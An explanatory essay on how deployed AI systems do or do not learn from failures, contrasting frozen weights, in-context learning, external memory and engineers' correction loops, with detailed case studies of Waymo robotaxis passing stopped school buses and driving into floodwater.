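# Whether a deployed AI system can learn to avoid a hazard from its own experience

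## What counts as learning in a deployed system

A driver who skids on an icy bend usually takes the next one more slowly, even that same afternoon, without anyone retraining her. She has learned from experience to avoid a hazard, meaning a situation in which usual behaviour can cause harm. A self-driving car that skids on the same bend has not learned this, because it starts the next morning with the same software and will take the bend at the same speed unless somebody has changed something overnight.

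Most AI systems in real use resemble the car because of how engineers build them. A neural network contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how strongly each unit in the network acts on the next. The weights start out random. During training, a program repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly, until the network does something useful. The developer then deploys the network, or puts it into use, and from then on the weights are normally frozen, meaning they no longer change. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news publication Transformer, gives the example of telling a chatbot that it did a good job, which has no effect on its weights.

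Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, are blunter. Once deployed, they write, AI models learn "essentially nothing", and the learning falls to human experts, who collect new data and rebuild the model when the old one no longer fits its surroundings. The three are arguing for an architecture of their own, so they have some interest in a dark picture of the present one. But regulators describe much the same thing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical software, calls such an algorithm "locked". In a discussion paper of 2019, the FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, the term means that the same input always gives the same result and that use does not change the algorithm. When the agency issued its final guidance on the subject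 in December 2024, Healthcare Dive described the AI devices then on the market as locked. (A chatbot that picks its words partly at random fails the first half of that definition and still has frozen weights.)

The EU's AI Act covers AI systems whether or not they adapt after deployment. Under the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The Commission's *Recital 12* page describes adaptiveness as self-learning that lets a system change while in use.

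### Where a failure can leave a lasting trace

Frozen weights do not settle the question, because the weights are only one of four places where a lesson can stay.

| Where the lesson sits | Who makes the change | How long it lasts | Do other copies receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Engineers, by retraining; in a few systems, an automatic process | Until later training wears it away | Yes, once the new release reaches them |
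| The current input | The user, or the system in the course of its task | Until the session ends or the text drops out | No |
| An external memory | The system or its user, in a store that developers built | Until someone deletes the entry or the search stops finding it | Only if they read from the same store |
| Rules and restrictions around the system | Engineers, operators or a regulator | Until someone lifts them | Yes, wherever the operator applies them |

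Retraining uses new data to change the weights, usually offline, with tests and a new release afterwards. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey and proposal on how AI agents might learn in service, the system can use a lesson stored in the weights without looking anything up, and the lesson may carry over to situations beyond the one that produced it. However, once training has spread an experience over the weights, finding it, tracing its origin, giving it an expiry date or deleting it becomes much harder. New training can also damage old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

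If a chatbot's weights changed with every piece of feedback, hostile users could easily teach it to be racist, and enough updates from well-meaning users would probably erase its original training too, according to Transformer. The computer scientist Yejin Choi adds in the same article that if a model goes on learning after release, the safety tests it passed before release may no longer be valid. The FDA's 2024 guidance does provide for modifications that software makes automatically, as well as those that need a human decision, as the National Law Review explains.

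A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, responds to the text in its current input, which can include an account of its last mistake. If a user tells a coding assistant that its last command deleted the wrong folder, the assistant may well avoid that command for the rest of the session. This is in-context learning, in which the input changes the model's behaviour while its weights stay the same. It takes effect almost instantly, but the next session starts without it. Even within a session, performance can fall sharply as the text gets longer or depending on where the relevant part appears.

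An external memory lets information last beyond a single session. A file of notes or a database outside the model stores a record, and a program later searches it and puts the relevant entry back into the model's input. This is what happens when the chatbot Claude seems to remember a user. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on agents (language models that take actions with software tools) that build up a library of reusable skills, starts from the premise that if the weights are fixed, all adaptation has to come through the input, and memory is one way to add to the input. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports lasting gains for an agent of this sort with no change to its weights.

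Saving a note to a file is not enough to change a system's behaviour. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* gives four conditions for that change. The store must preserve the note, the search must retrieve it at the right moment, the model must use it in its reasoning, and the result must be better than it would have been without the note. As the store fills, an old warning can rank so low in the search results that it is effectively lost.

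Other corrections do not change the model. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate layer of software in each of the company's robotaxis that checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law. Engineers can tighten a check in such a layer without changing the driving model. An operating restriction is a cruder correction that keeps the system out of a situation it cannot handle, for instance by taking the cars off the road when the temperature drops below freezing. This makes people safer but does not improve the system's ability to drive on ice.

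### The engineers' correction loop

For a system with frozen weights and no memory of its own, a failure leads to better behaviour only if people take it through detection, diagnosis, data collection or rule-writing, training or patching, validation and rollout. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's version of this process. An AI model called the Critic flags poor driving in the logs. Waymo then generates better ways of handling the flagged events and uses them as training data. The Critic checks the retrained driver in simulation, and Waymo releases it only after finding no unreasonable risk under its safety framework. The 2026 post adds feedback from riders and communities as a second source of flags. Neither post reports how long one loop takes or what share of flagged events end in a fix.

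Learning can stall at any of the steps, and detection is the worst place for that to happen. A collision usually leaves a record, but a slide that ends safely in an empty lane may leave nothing that anyone looks at. Severe failures can also be missed. Two US senators point out in a letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) that Tesla's automatic reporting receives no data when a crash destroys the car's communications unit, as has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. They also complain that federal crash reports leave out near-misses with children and cases where a car passes a school bus with its stop arm out.

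If nobody records a failure, there is no event to diagnose and no example to train on, so the software will do the same thing next time. Better processing afterwards does not help much. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* points out that later work on an agent's stored notes cannot reliably recover evidence that was never written down.

A failure is hard to diagnose when the record is incomplete or ambiguous. If a car skids on ice, the record may not show whether the car detected the ice and still drove too fast or never detected it, and the two faults need different fixes. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviewed 956 crashes in its inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot, a system that steers and brakes under a driver's supervision. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), it set aside 489 of them, about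 half. In some, the other vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use, and in others there was too little data to judge.

Then somebody has to turn the diagnosis into training data or a rule, and one event is seldom enough. *Memento-Skills* includes a comic dialogue in which a student wants to retrain a model on the 200 or so support tickets it got wrong. His professor tells him that the model would overfit, meaning it would fit those tickets and little else. Engineers therefore gather or generate similar cases, and how widely the fix applies depends on what they count as similar. If the hazard is ice, for example, they have to decide whether to include ice under fresh snow or ice on a bridge at night. The range of situations that the data or rules address is called their coverage. Dupoux and colleagues argue that a bigger training set alone will not close the gaps in coverage, because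 real life changes over time and always contains cases that were not in the data.

Training may have to wait for computing time, whereas a patch can be so easy that people stop there. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes this pattern in business software, in which people edit the model's instructions and close the ticket, and the same kind of mistake eventually comes back.

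Validation has to show that the fix works and that the update has not caused a regression, which is a new fault in behaviour that was sound before. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company predicts before a release whether the system is ready and later compares the prediction with road data, but the industry has no consensus on how to show readiness. More testing catches more regressions but leaves the known fault on the road for longer. Faster testing shortens this delay but does not eliminate it.

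The FDA paper separates "learning", in which the algorithm acquires a new behaviour, from "updating", in which the new version goes into use. A fix protects nobody until it is in use, so the correction delay runs from the first known failure to the moment the fix is running on every affected system. This delay can be long. In the Autopilot case, eighteen months passed just between NHTSA deepening its inquiry in June 2022 and Tesla filing a recall covering about two million cars in December 2023. The remedy gave drivers better warnings and clearer signals but did not teach the system to steer differently.

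### How often the failure repeats in the meantime

A simple product gives the cost of the delay:

expected repeats before the fix = encounters per week × chance of failure per encounter × weeks of correction delay

In an invented example, a fleet meets 5,000 icy bends a week, fails at one in a thousand, and waits eight weeks for the fix. That makes an average of 5,000 × 0.001 × 8 = 40 repeats of a failure that the engineers already know about. This assumes that the number of bends and the failure rate hold steady. A cold snap or a growing fleet would raise the number of repeats.

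Halving either the delay or the number of encounters halves the number of repeats. Operating restrictions are appealing because they reduce encounters. If the operator takes the cars off icy roads after one week, the expected number of repeats drops from 40 to 5, even though the cars' driving has not improved.

The formula counts time from the first *known* failure, which makes systems with poor record-keeping look better than they are. Suppose only one failure in twenty leaves a trace that anyone notices (another invented figure). Then on average nineteen failures pass before one enters the loop. At five failures a week, that adds about four weeks in which nobody is working on the problem.

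Rare failures raise a different problem, because a system can't learn from a failure until it happens. If the chance of failure were one in a million, the expected number of repeats would fall to 0.04, but the same fleet would wait 200 weeks on average, nearly four years, for its first failure. If that failure kills someone, even a quick correction comes too late to prevent the death. Waymo makes this argument for simulation in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the car, since some rare events can then occur in simulation before they occur on a road.

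### One learner or every copy

A person can learn from a single skid, but hardly anyone else learns from it. If a thousand drivers each need to skid before they slow down on ice, there will be a thousand skids. With the figures above, a thousand cars running the same software would have the first failure and about 40 repeats. After a good fix, all of them would take the bend slowly, including cars that have never driven on ice and cars built next year. Waymo (2023) described its updates to the fleet in these terms, "as if a driving lesson for one teaches the whole fleet".

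The comparison favors the fleet, because it assumes that the fix works and ignores what people learn from driving instructors and road signs. It also obscures the fact that, during the eight-week wait, the car that skidded is no better at avoiding the hazard than the others and can skid on the same bend again that evening. A release also spreads regressions as efficiently as fixes, so a wrong lesson reaches every copy of the software, whereas a wrong lesson that a driver draws from a skid stays with that driver.

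External memory can fall on either side of this divide, depending on how many agents use it. Notes that belong to one user's assistant are like one person's experience. A store that thousands of agents read from is closer to a software release, and a bad note in it can reach all of them.

### How to tell whether a system has learned

We can test any case by asking whether behaviour in the same kind of situation improved, what change improved it, who made that change, how long the improvement took, and whether it lasted.

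"The same kind" needs some care. A car that slows only at the bend where it skidded has memorised a place. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* distinguishes a repeat of the same episode, a new variant of the same task, and a different task with the same underlying structure, each a harder test than the one before. For improvement, the paper proposes running the system on matched tasks with its accumulated experience and again with that experience wiped, and taking the difference in performance:

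ΔP = P(with experience) − P(after reset)

Without such a comparison, an apparent gain could come from easier tasks, a longer input or more computing time. To test whether the gain lasts, the paper proposes measuring it immediately and again after a delay and other updates, then dividing the later gain by the first. If experience raises an agent's success rate from 60% to 80%, and a month later the agent scores 70% while a reset copy still scores 60%, half of the gain remains.

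Evidence from public roads is less precise because nobody can erase a fleet's experience and repeat the same winter without it. Engineers can run the old and new releases through the same simulated scenes, but outsiders mostly have to count incidents after the fix. When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024, it opened a new inquiry into whether Tesla's recall remedy had worked.

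## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses

When a US school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign, known as the stop arm, from its side. On a two-lane road, drivers in both directions must then stop and wait. Between 2014 and 2023, other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses, according to the NHTSA statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026).

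In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. Waymo relied on its engineers to correct the fault, and the dates are unusually clear because the company filed a chronology with its recall. That filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), is the best source on what went wrong inside the software, but it is Waymo's own account, and outsiders have had little means of checking it.

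### An update that broke sound behaviour

Waymo's software includes features that keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. If a car calculates that it is in the way of one, it moves. These features had been in the software for some time, and Waymo says they had not caused problems at school buses.

On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a software update that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. Most of the fleet had the update by mid-September. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was holding up the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

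A hypothetical example shows how this can happen even if nobody changes the rule that causes the error. Suppose a car faces a stopped school bus on a narrow street, and its rule is to clear the way if the bus is more than 50% likely to be trying to pull out. The old prediction method puts the chance at 10%, so the car stays where it is. The new method may be more accurate in general, perhaps because it detects city buses leaving their stops sooner, but it puts the chance for this school bus at 60%, so the car drives past the children to clear the way.

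This is a regression, and tests could miss one like it if they check the predictions and the rule separately. The new predictions may match recorded traffic better than the old ones did, and the rule is unchanged, but the fault appears only when both run together in front of a school bus.

Waymo reversed the software's priorities, so that staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out now takes precedence over getting out of the way. In the invented example, the prediction would still be 60%, but the car would stay stopped. This change is more robust than adjusting the predictions, which a later release could shift again. However, it can work only if the software has recognised that the vehicle in front is a school bus with its signals on.

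### Fifty-six days

| Event | Date in 2025 | Days after the first known event |
|---|---|---|
| Release with the new prediction method | 20 August | −33 |
| First known event | 22 September | 0 |
| NHTSA opens an investigation | 17 October | 25 |
| Austin school district writes to Waymo | 29 October | 37 |
| Waymo decides on a hotfix | 30 October | 38 |
| First cars receive it | 5 November | 44 |
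| All affected cars have it | 17 November | 56 |
| Waymo decides to file a recall | 2 December | 71 |
| Waymo files the recall | 10 December | 79 |

The correction delay was therefore 56 days. The recall changed nothing on the cars, because all 3,067 vehicles it covered had been running the new software for more than three weeks when Waymo filed it.

Detection was quick by comparison. On 22 September, when the faulty release had been on most of the fleet for about a week, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. The company found the incident through its own monitoring, and police issued no ticket. Engineers identified it as the first case of the new fault in October, while investigating a rise in the number of times the cars passed buses with the stop arm out.

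On 22 September, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street, stopped at a school bus and then drove around the front of it and down its left side while children were getting off on the right. A video of the incident led NHTSA to open its investigation, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

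Waymo vehicles had also passed stopped school buses in Austin. The school district's buses have cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arm, but none of its drivers had reported a Waymo. After the Atlanta video, the district reviewed its footage and found Waymos committing the violation, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* (2025). It had 12 recorded violations by 29 October, when its lawyers wrote to Waymo. The next day, Waymo's committee decided on the hotfix, a software update outside the normal release schedule. The company credits its own engineers' analysis, and it is unclear from the dates alone how much the letter or the federal investigation hurried the decision.

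Philip Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, suspects that the recorded cases are a small fraction of the total, because many places have no cameras on their school buses. This is another instance of the detection problem, and Austin became the centre of the story partly because its buses had cameras.

Of the 56 days, 38 passed before Waymo decided to send out a fix. The first cars received it six days later, and the last cars 12 days after that. A gradual rollout limits the number of cars affected if the hotfix itself contains a regression. Most of the delay came before the rollout, in recognising the pattern, finding its cause and writing the change. Waymo knows of 12 traffic citations that it links to the fault, the first on 25 September and the last on 14 November. All were issued for incidents during the 56 days, an average of 1.5 a week.

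On 20 November, in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), Austin ISD's lawyers demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. This would have been a quicker way to prevent most of the expected repeat violations, because it would have removed most of the cars' encounters with school buses. Waymo disagreed with the district's view of the risk and declined. Four days after the demand, NHTSA's Tanya Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked the company whether it had stopped service during those hours or planned to.

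### Violations after the fix

In its letter, the district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote that it had updated its software to address the problem. In one of those five, the car stopped for a student who was crossing and then drove on while the student was still in the road.

The violations continued after the rollout. On 1 December a Waymo passed a bus that had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to the school district's police chief in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* (2025). He concluded that the November changes had not solved the problem.

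In early December, the district offered Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers for testing. Waymo brought two cars and the tests lasted four hours, the district's transport director told School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it was collecting data on different light patterns and conditions. This was the data-gathering step of the correction loop, carried out at the request of the people at risk. The tests did not immediately stop the violations. The cars committed three more between 11 and 19 December and another on 12 January 2026, bringing the total to 24.

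Waymo claimed "material improvement" after the rollout, but the size of any improvement depends on the school calendar. There were five violations in the eight weeks after the rollout, compared with 1.5 a week before it. If violations had kept arriving independently at the old rate, eight full school weeks would have brought 12 on average, with only about a 2% chance of five or fewer. But those weeks included Thanksgiving and Christmas, when school buses mostly stay parked. If three of the eight weeks were holidays, the expected number drops to 7.5, and the chance of five or fewer rises to about one in four. A change in the number of Waymo cars in Austin would also change the expected number.

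On 6 November 2026, nearly a year after the rollout, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to establish whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after the ... remedy date". The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

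A query is a set of questions, not a finding that the fix failed, although it can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall. Most of the incidents NHTSA knew of could also have come after the fix even if the weekly rate fell. In an invented example, 20 incidents in the 13 weeks before the remedy date and 30 in the 50 weeks after it would mean the rate fell from about 1.5 to 0.6 per week. The real numbers are not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a post on a small blog whose writers read the filing, reports that NHTSA marked the total as confidential.

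Austin's public count shows the opposite pattern. Of the 24 violations Austin had announced by mid-January, 19 came before the remedy date, so NHTSA must be using a different list. That list may leave out some of Austin's early cases. It may also include incidents from later in 2026, from other cities or from Waymo's own records, any of which would mean that the problem lasted longer, or occurred in more places, than the Austin figures suggest.

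Waymo's reply is hard to assess for similar reasons. A citation requires a camera or a police officer, and the first event in Waymo's chronology led to no citation. The months since March also include the summer holidays. Still, the Austin buses have cameras and were running again in the autumn, so if the district's records confirmed that Waymo received no tickets there, that would be real evidence of improvement. The query was still open on 20 November 2026, when The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reported two further Waymo recalls for other hazards.

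### More than one cause

The continuing violations may come from faults that the hotfix never addressed, since different faults can cause a car to pass a stopped school bus. The violations therefore don't prove that the hotfix did not work.

The district counted 19 violations, compared with Waymo's 12 citations, and some of the 19 happened too early to be caused by the recalled fault. The footage in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* (2025) begins on 19 August, the first day of school. That was one day before the date of the faulty release and about four weeks before most cars had it. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. Some of those may be earlier still. The new prediction method probably did not cause the violations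 in the first days of term.

Other incidents do not fit the recall's description of a car that has stopped or is stopping and then sets off too soon. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* (2025), many of the Austin videos show this fault, but in others the car never stops, or drives past the first stop arm and halts abruptly beside the bus before passing the second. A car that never stops may have failed to recognise the bus or its signals. Waymo's interest in light patterns at the December session suggests that its engineers suspected something like this. The company explained the Atlanta incident differently, saying that the bus was blocking the driveway its car was leaving and that the lights and stop sign were not visible from there.

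Any of the cars involved in the five violations after Waymo's letter of 5 November might still have been running the old software. The rollout of the updates began that day, and the last of the five violations happened on 14 November, three days before the rollout ended. The district took the violations as evidence that the updates did not work. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the software version on each car at the time of each incident, which would show whether these cars had been updated. The distinction made no practical difference to the district, since the cars were still passing its buses.

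The best-documented incident, on 12 January 2026, had yet another cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot regulate, published a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Shortly before eight in the morning, a bus was picking up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

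The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by before the worker answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the stop arms, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

The software at first correctly stopped the car and sent a remote worker a question that accurately identified the hazard. The worker gave the wrong answer and may have had a poor view of the bus or too little time, but the NTSB has not yet said why. Changing the order of priorities in the driving software would not fix this, because once the system accepts that the bus has no active signals, it has no reason to wait. Possible fixes are a better view for the worker, a second opinion, or a rule that no remote answer can release a car from a stop arm that its own sensors have detected. NHTSA had asked Waymo about the role of remote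 assistance at school buses on 3 December, nearly six weeks earlier.

By a rough estimate, causes other than the recalled fault could account for the violations Austin recorded after the hotfix. If all 12 of Waymo's citations were among the district's 19 violations, the remaining seven had other causes. Those seven occurred over about 13 weeks, or roughly one every two weeks. If the hotfix had completely removed the recalled fault and changed nothing else, Austin could have expected about four more violations in the next eight weeks, or about three after allowing for holidays. It recorded five, but with numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance.

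So the Austin record up to mid-January is compatible with either a hotfix that worked exactly as Waymo intended or one that only partly worked. Either way, the hotfix covered too little, because the engineers had corrected one way the hazard could arise while others remained.

### The comparison with human drivers

Assistant Chief Travis Pickford of Austin's school police told FOX 7 Austin that the district had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles passing its buses, so Waymo's 24 were "a small drop in the bucket". But he said that about 98% of those who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. The comparison implies that people learn from a ticket and Waymo does not. An opinion piece in the trade publication School Transportation News, *intersection of autonomous vehicles and school buses*, puts the share of human drivers who reoffend lower, at 1%.

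The 98% does not show that anyone learned anything. Take an invented driver who meets one stopped school bus a week and wrongly passes one in every thousand. She gets a ticket at the start of an 18-week semester and pays no attention to it. Her chance of getting through the remaining weeks without a second violation is

0.999¹⁸ ≈ 0.982

or 98.2%. A thousand drivers like her would produce Pickford's figure without a single one of them changing how they drive. Those who got their ticket halfway through the semester would do better still, since they would have only nine weeks left in which to fail.

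Under different assumptions, the same figure would be strong evidence of learning. If the typical cited driver passes one stopped bus in twenty, a driver whose behaviour didn't change would have only about a 40% chance of going 18 weeks without passing another, and a result of 98% would mean that the tickets had worked very well. People who get caught are probably worse than average at stopping for buses, so the truth may lie somewhere between the two cases, but the percentage alone is not enough to determine where.

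A reported fall in the district's violations would be another sign of human learning, but it may not have happened. Its transport director told School Transportation News that there were 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year before the current camera programme and a little over 7,000 now. He attributed the fall to fewer repeat offenders. But NewsNation reported more than 6,700 citations between August 2025 and some point before the end of that year, so the 7,000 looks like the total for about half a school year.

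The police also count each human driver as a separate offender but all of Waymo's cars as one, because the cars share a single registered owner. Six vehicles, one of them a Waymo, illegally passed the bus on East Oltorf Street. If all six received tickets, the five other drivers would probably be recorded as first-time offenders, most of whom would never appear again, while the Waymo's ticket would be recorded as another repeat offence.

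Counting violations by car would make Waymo look far better. If 24 violations fell at random on a hypothetical fleet of 200 cars, about 94% of the cars with a violation would have only one. But counting this way would be just as misleading, because the cars all run the same software. The fleet is the right unit for judging learning, but its record has to be judged against its exposure, which is many times that of any one driver. A person who met as many stopped school buses in a week as Waymo's fleet does would also get repeat tickets, unless she was close to perfect.

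The number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus would settle the matter. It would have to be compared for the same human drivers before and after a ticket, and for Waymo's fleet before the August release, during the weeks of the regression and after 17 November. If a ticket cut the drivers' rate by nine-tenths within weeks and the hotfix cut the fleet's by half after two months, the police would be right that the fleet learned more slowly. The fleet could still have been safer if its rate was lower than the drivers' throughout.

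Neither Waymo nor NHTSA appears to have published such a rate. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers improperly pass school buses, but the recall report doesn't include the figures. In December 2025, NHTSA asked how many times each Waymo vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the number needed to calculate the rate. The closest public answer is a statement by Waymo's chief safety officer, quoted by Blad, that the cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country and do so better than people.

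That statement allows a crude lower limit on the violation rate. If "thousands" means between 2,000 and 9,000 encounters a week nationwide, the 1.5 violations a week that Austin recorded in the autumn amount to roughly two to eight per 10,000 encounters. The true rate for that period must have been higher, because this estimate divides one city's violations by all cities' encounters. For human drivers, Blad gives a survey-based estimate of 42 million illegal passes a year, also without a count of how often they met a stopped bus.

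## Waymo robotaxis on flooded roads and in closed freeway lanes

Once Waymo's engineers had found the school-bus fault, they could write a fix and send it to every car within weeks. In April 2026 the company's robotaxis began to have trouble with floodwater and with freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo had no fix ready for either problem, and first responded to each by restricting the cars' operation.

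### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. The flood then swept it into Salado Creek, as Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports.

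Waymo changed the operating rules for all 3,791 affected cars that same day. It used weather controls and altered maps to keep them away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Four days later, its safety board decided to issue a recall. In the recall filing, Waymo described the restriction as an interim remedy and said it was developing a final one. On 11 May, in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, NHTSA (2026) told Waymo to amend the filing because it did not yet describe a final remedy.

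Waymo responded within a day, counting from when the car ended up in the creek, which is where the filing's chronology starts. About two weeks earlier, floodwater had stranded another empty Waymo near McCullough Avenue in San Antonio, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (2026). Waymo presumably knew about it, since someone had to retrieve the car. The report does not say whether the car had detected the water, so it is unclear whether it had the same fault. If it did, the correction delay should be counted from early April, and Waymo missed a chance to impose the restriction before the second car drove into the water.

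### A storm that came before the warning

A month later, on 20 May, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta. Waymo's restriction was in force, but several cars drove into the water. The company told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that one car needed recovery and "a handful" of others got stuck for a time (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). Waymo said the flooding began before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory. It uses such alerts as one of several inputs to its weather monitoring.

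One of the newspaper's videographers, Rachael Knudsen, was in a Waymo that afternoon, and a 20-minute trip took her two and a half hours. By her account, the car first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park. A remote worker had to reverse it out. About fifteen minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, jerked to a halt and sat there for five to ten minutes before getting out by itself. Then it got stuck again under a bridge after taking the lane with more water. Cars in the other lane were getting through more easily.

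A human driver who had just needed help to get out of a flooded car park would almost certainly have approached the next patch of water more carefully. Nothing in Knudsen's account suggests that the car did. A simple rule that lowered its speed and its tolerance for water after each stranding would have made it more careful without changing its weights. This is one passenger's story, but outsiders rarely get more direct evidence of whether a robotaxi learns within a single trip.

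Waymo's restriction on service grew from certain roads in certain weather to whole cities. By 21 May the company had stopped service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. San Antonio, the fifth city, had been without passenger service since April.

A rough formula shows how much a restriction of this kind can achieve:

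expected entries = floods in the cars' way × share that the restriction misses × chance that a car enters a flood it meets

Say that a fleet would meet 100 floods in a season and drives into 30% of those it meets. That makes 30 entries. If a restriction keeps the cars away from four floods in five, the number drops to 6, on the first day and without a single new training example. But the last factor is still 30%, and the missed floods tend to come together, because one badly forecast storm can put twenty streets under water in an afternoon. Better software that halved the last factor would cut the 30 entries to 15 without any forecasting, or to 3 in combination with the restriction. (All these figures are invented.)

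Some floods, such as one from a burst water main, come without a forecast. The Journal-Constitution asked Waymo how a car would respond to a flood like that, and the company did not answer. Weather controls would not help, and until somebody updated the map, the outcome would depend on how the car itself handled the water.

Restrictions can also interrupt service for months. In the second week of May, Texas Public Radio expected passenger service in San Antonio to return within days, but it returned in mid-September, according to *Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers after flood waters swept away* (Karlis, 2026). Cars that stay away from floods also record very few of them, so restrictions limit the data that engineers need for a lasting fix. Waymo can simulate floods, but a simulated flood is only as accurate as its model of water. A Go program, by contrast, can play out exactly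 any position that its training missed.

### Detection, judgement and response

More data would not necessarily have stopped the car in San Antonio. A car has to detect floodwater, judge whether it can get through, and respond sensibly to that judgement, and any one of these steps can fail while the others work.

According to Waymo, the software detected the water on 20 April and recognised that it might be impassable, but the car responded wrongly. The filing defines the defect as the car's response on faster roads, where it "may slow but not stop" when it detects such water.

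Knudsen's ride seems to have gone wrong for a different reason. A car that enters a flood at normal speed has probably either not detected the water or mistaken it for a puddle. She thought it was "not able to sense the water that was ahead". Under the bridge, the car more likely made an error of judgement, since it took the deeper of two wet lanes. DPA's *Waymo's self-driving cars are getting stuck in floods* (2026) says that the software has difficulty with water depth. People also find depth hard to judge from a distance, because the surface hides the road.

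Suppose the software in a car like the one in San Antonio estimates a 70% chance that a flooded road is impassable, but its rule is to stop only above 90% and otherwise to slow down and continue. Engineers then retrain the network that makes the estimate on ten thousand more pictures of floods. The new estimate may still be 70%, and it may be correct, if seven in ten roads that look like this from fifty metres away are impassable. The car would then still drive into the water, because the threshold for stopping is too high.

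A sensible threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Leaving aside the inconvenience of a stop that turns out to be necessary, the car should stop if

p × harm of entering deep water > (1 − p) × harm of a needless stop

where p is the chance that the water is impassable. If driving into deep water is 50 times as bad as stopping for nothing, the car should stop whenever p is above 1/51, or about 2%. On a fast road a sudden stop is more dangerous, because somebody may run into the back of the car. If that brings the ratio down to 10, the threshold rises to 1/11, or about 9%, which is still nowhere near 90%.

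A low threshold for stopping causes many needless stops. SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) says older Waymos stopped completely in traffic over small puddles, and suggests that slowing without stopping was an overcorrection. This is SFist's guess, and the filing doesn't mention any such history. A fault like this could plausibly arise that way, though, because engineers who count only needless stops will welcome any change that reduces them.

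More data can help if it is the right kind. Pictures with measured depths might let the software split the roads it now rates at 70% into some at 99% and others at 5%, so that even a badly chosen threshold would do less damage. If a network learns how to respond from examples of driving, new examples can correct its response, provided they show a car stopping at the water's edge and the training treats stopping as correct. Even ten thousand clips that only label the water would not change the response.

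When passenger service returned to San Antonio, Waymo had changed both the restriction and the driving. *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (CultureMap San Antonio, 2026) describes alerts that react faster to changing weather, and software that detects floodwater better and adjusts the car's route. It is unclear whether Waymo regards these changes as the final remedy NHTSA had asked for, since no amended filing that says so appears to be public.

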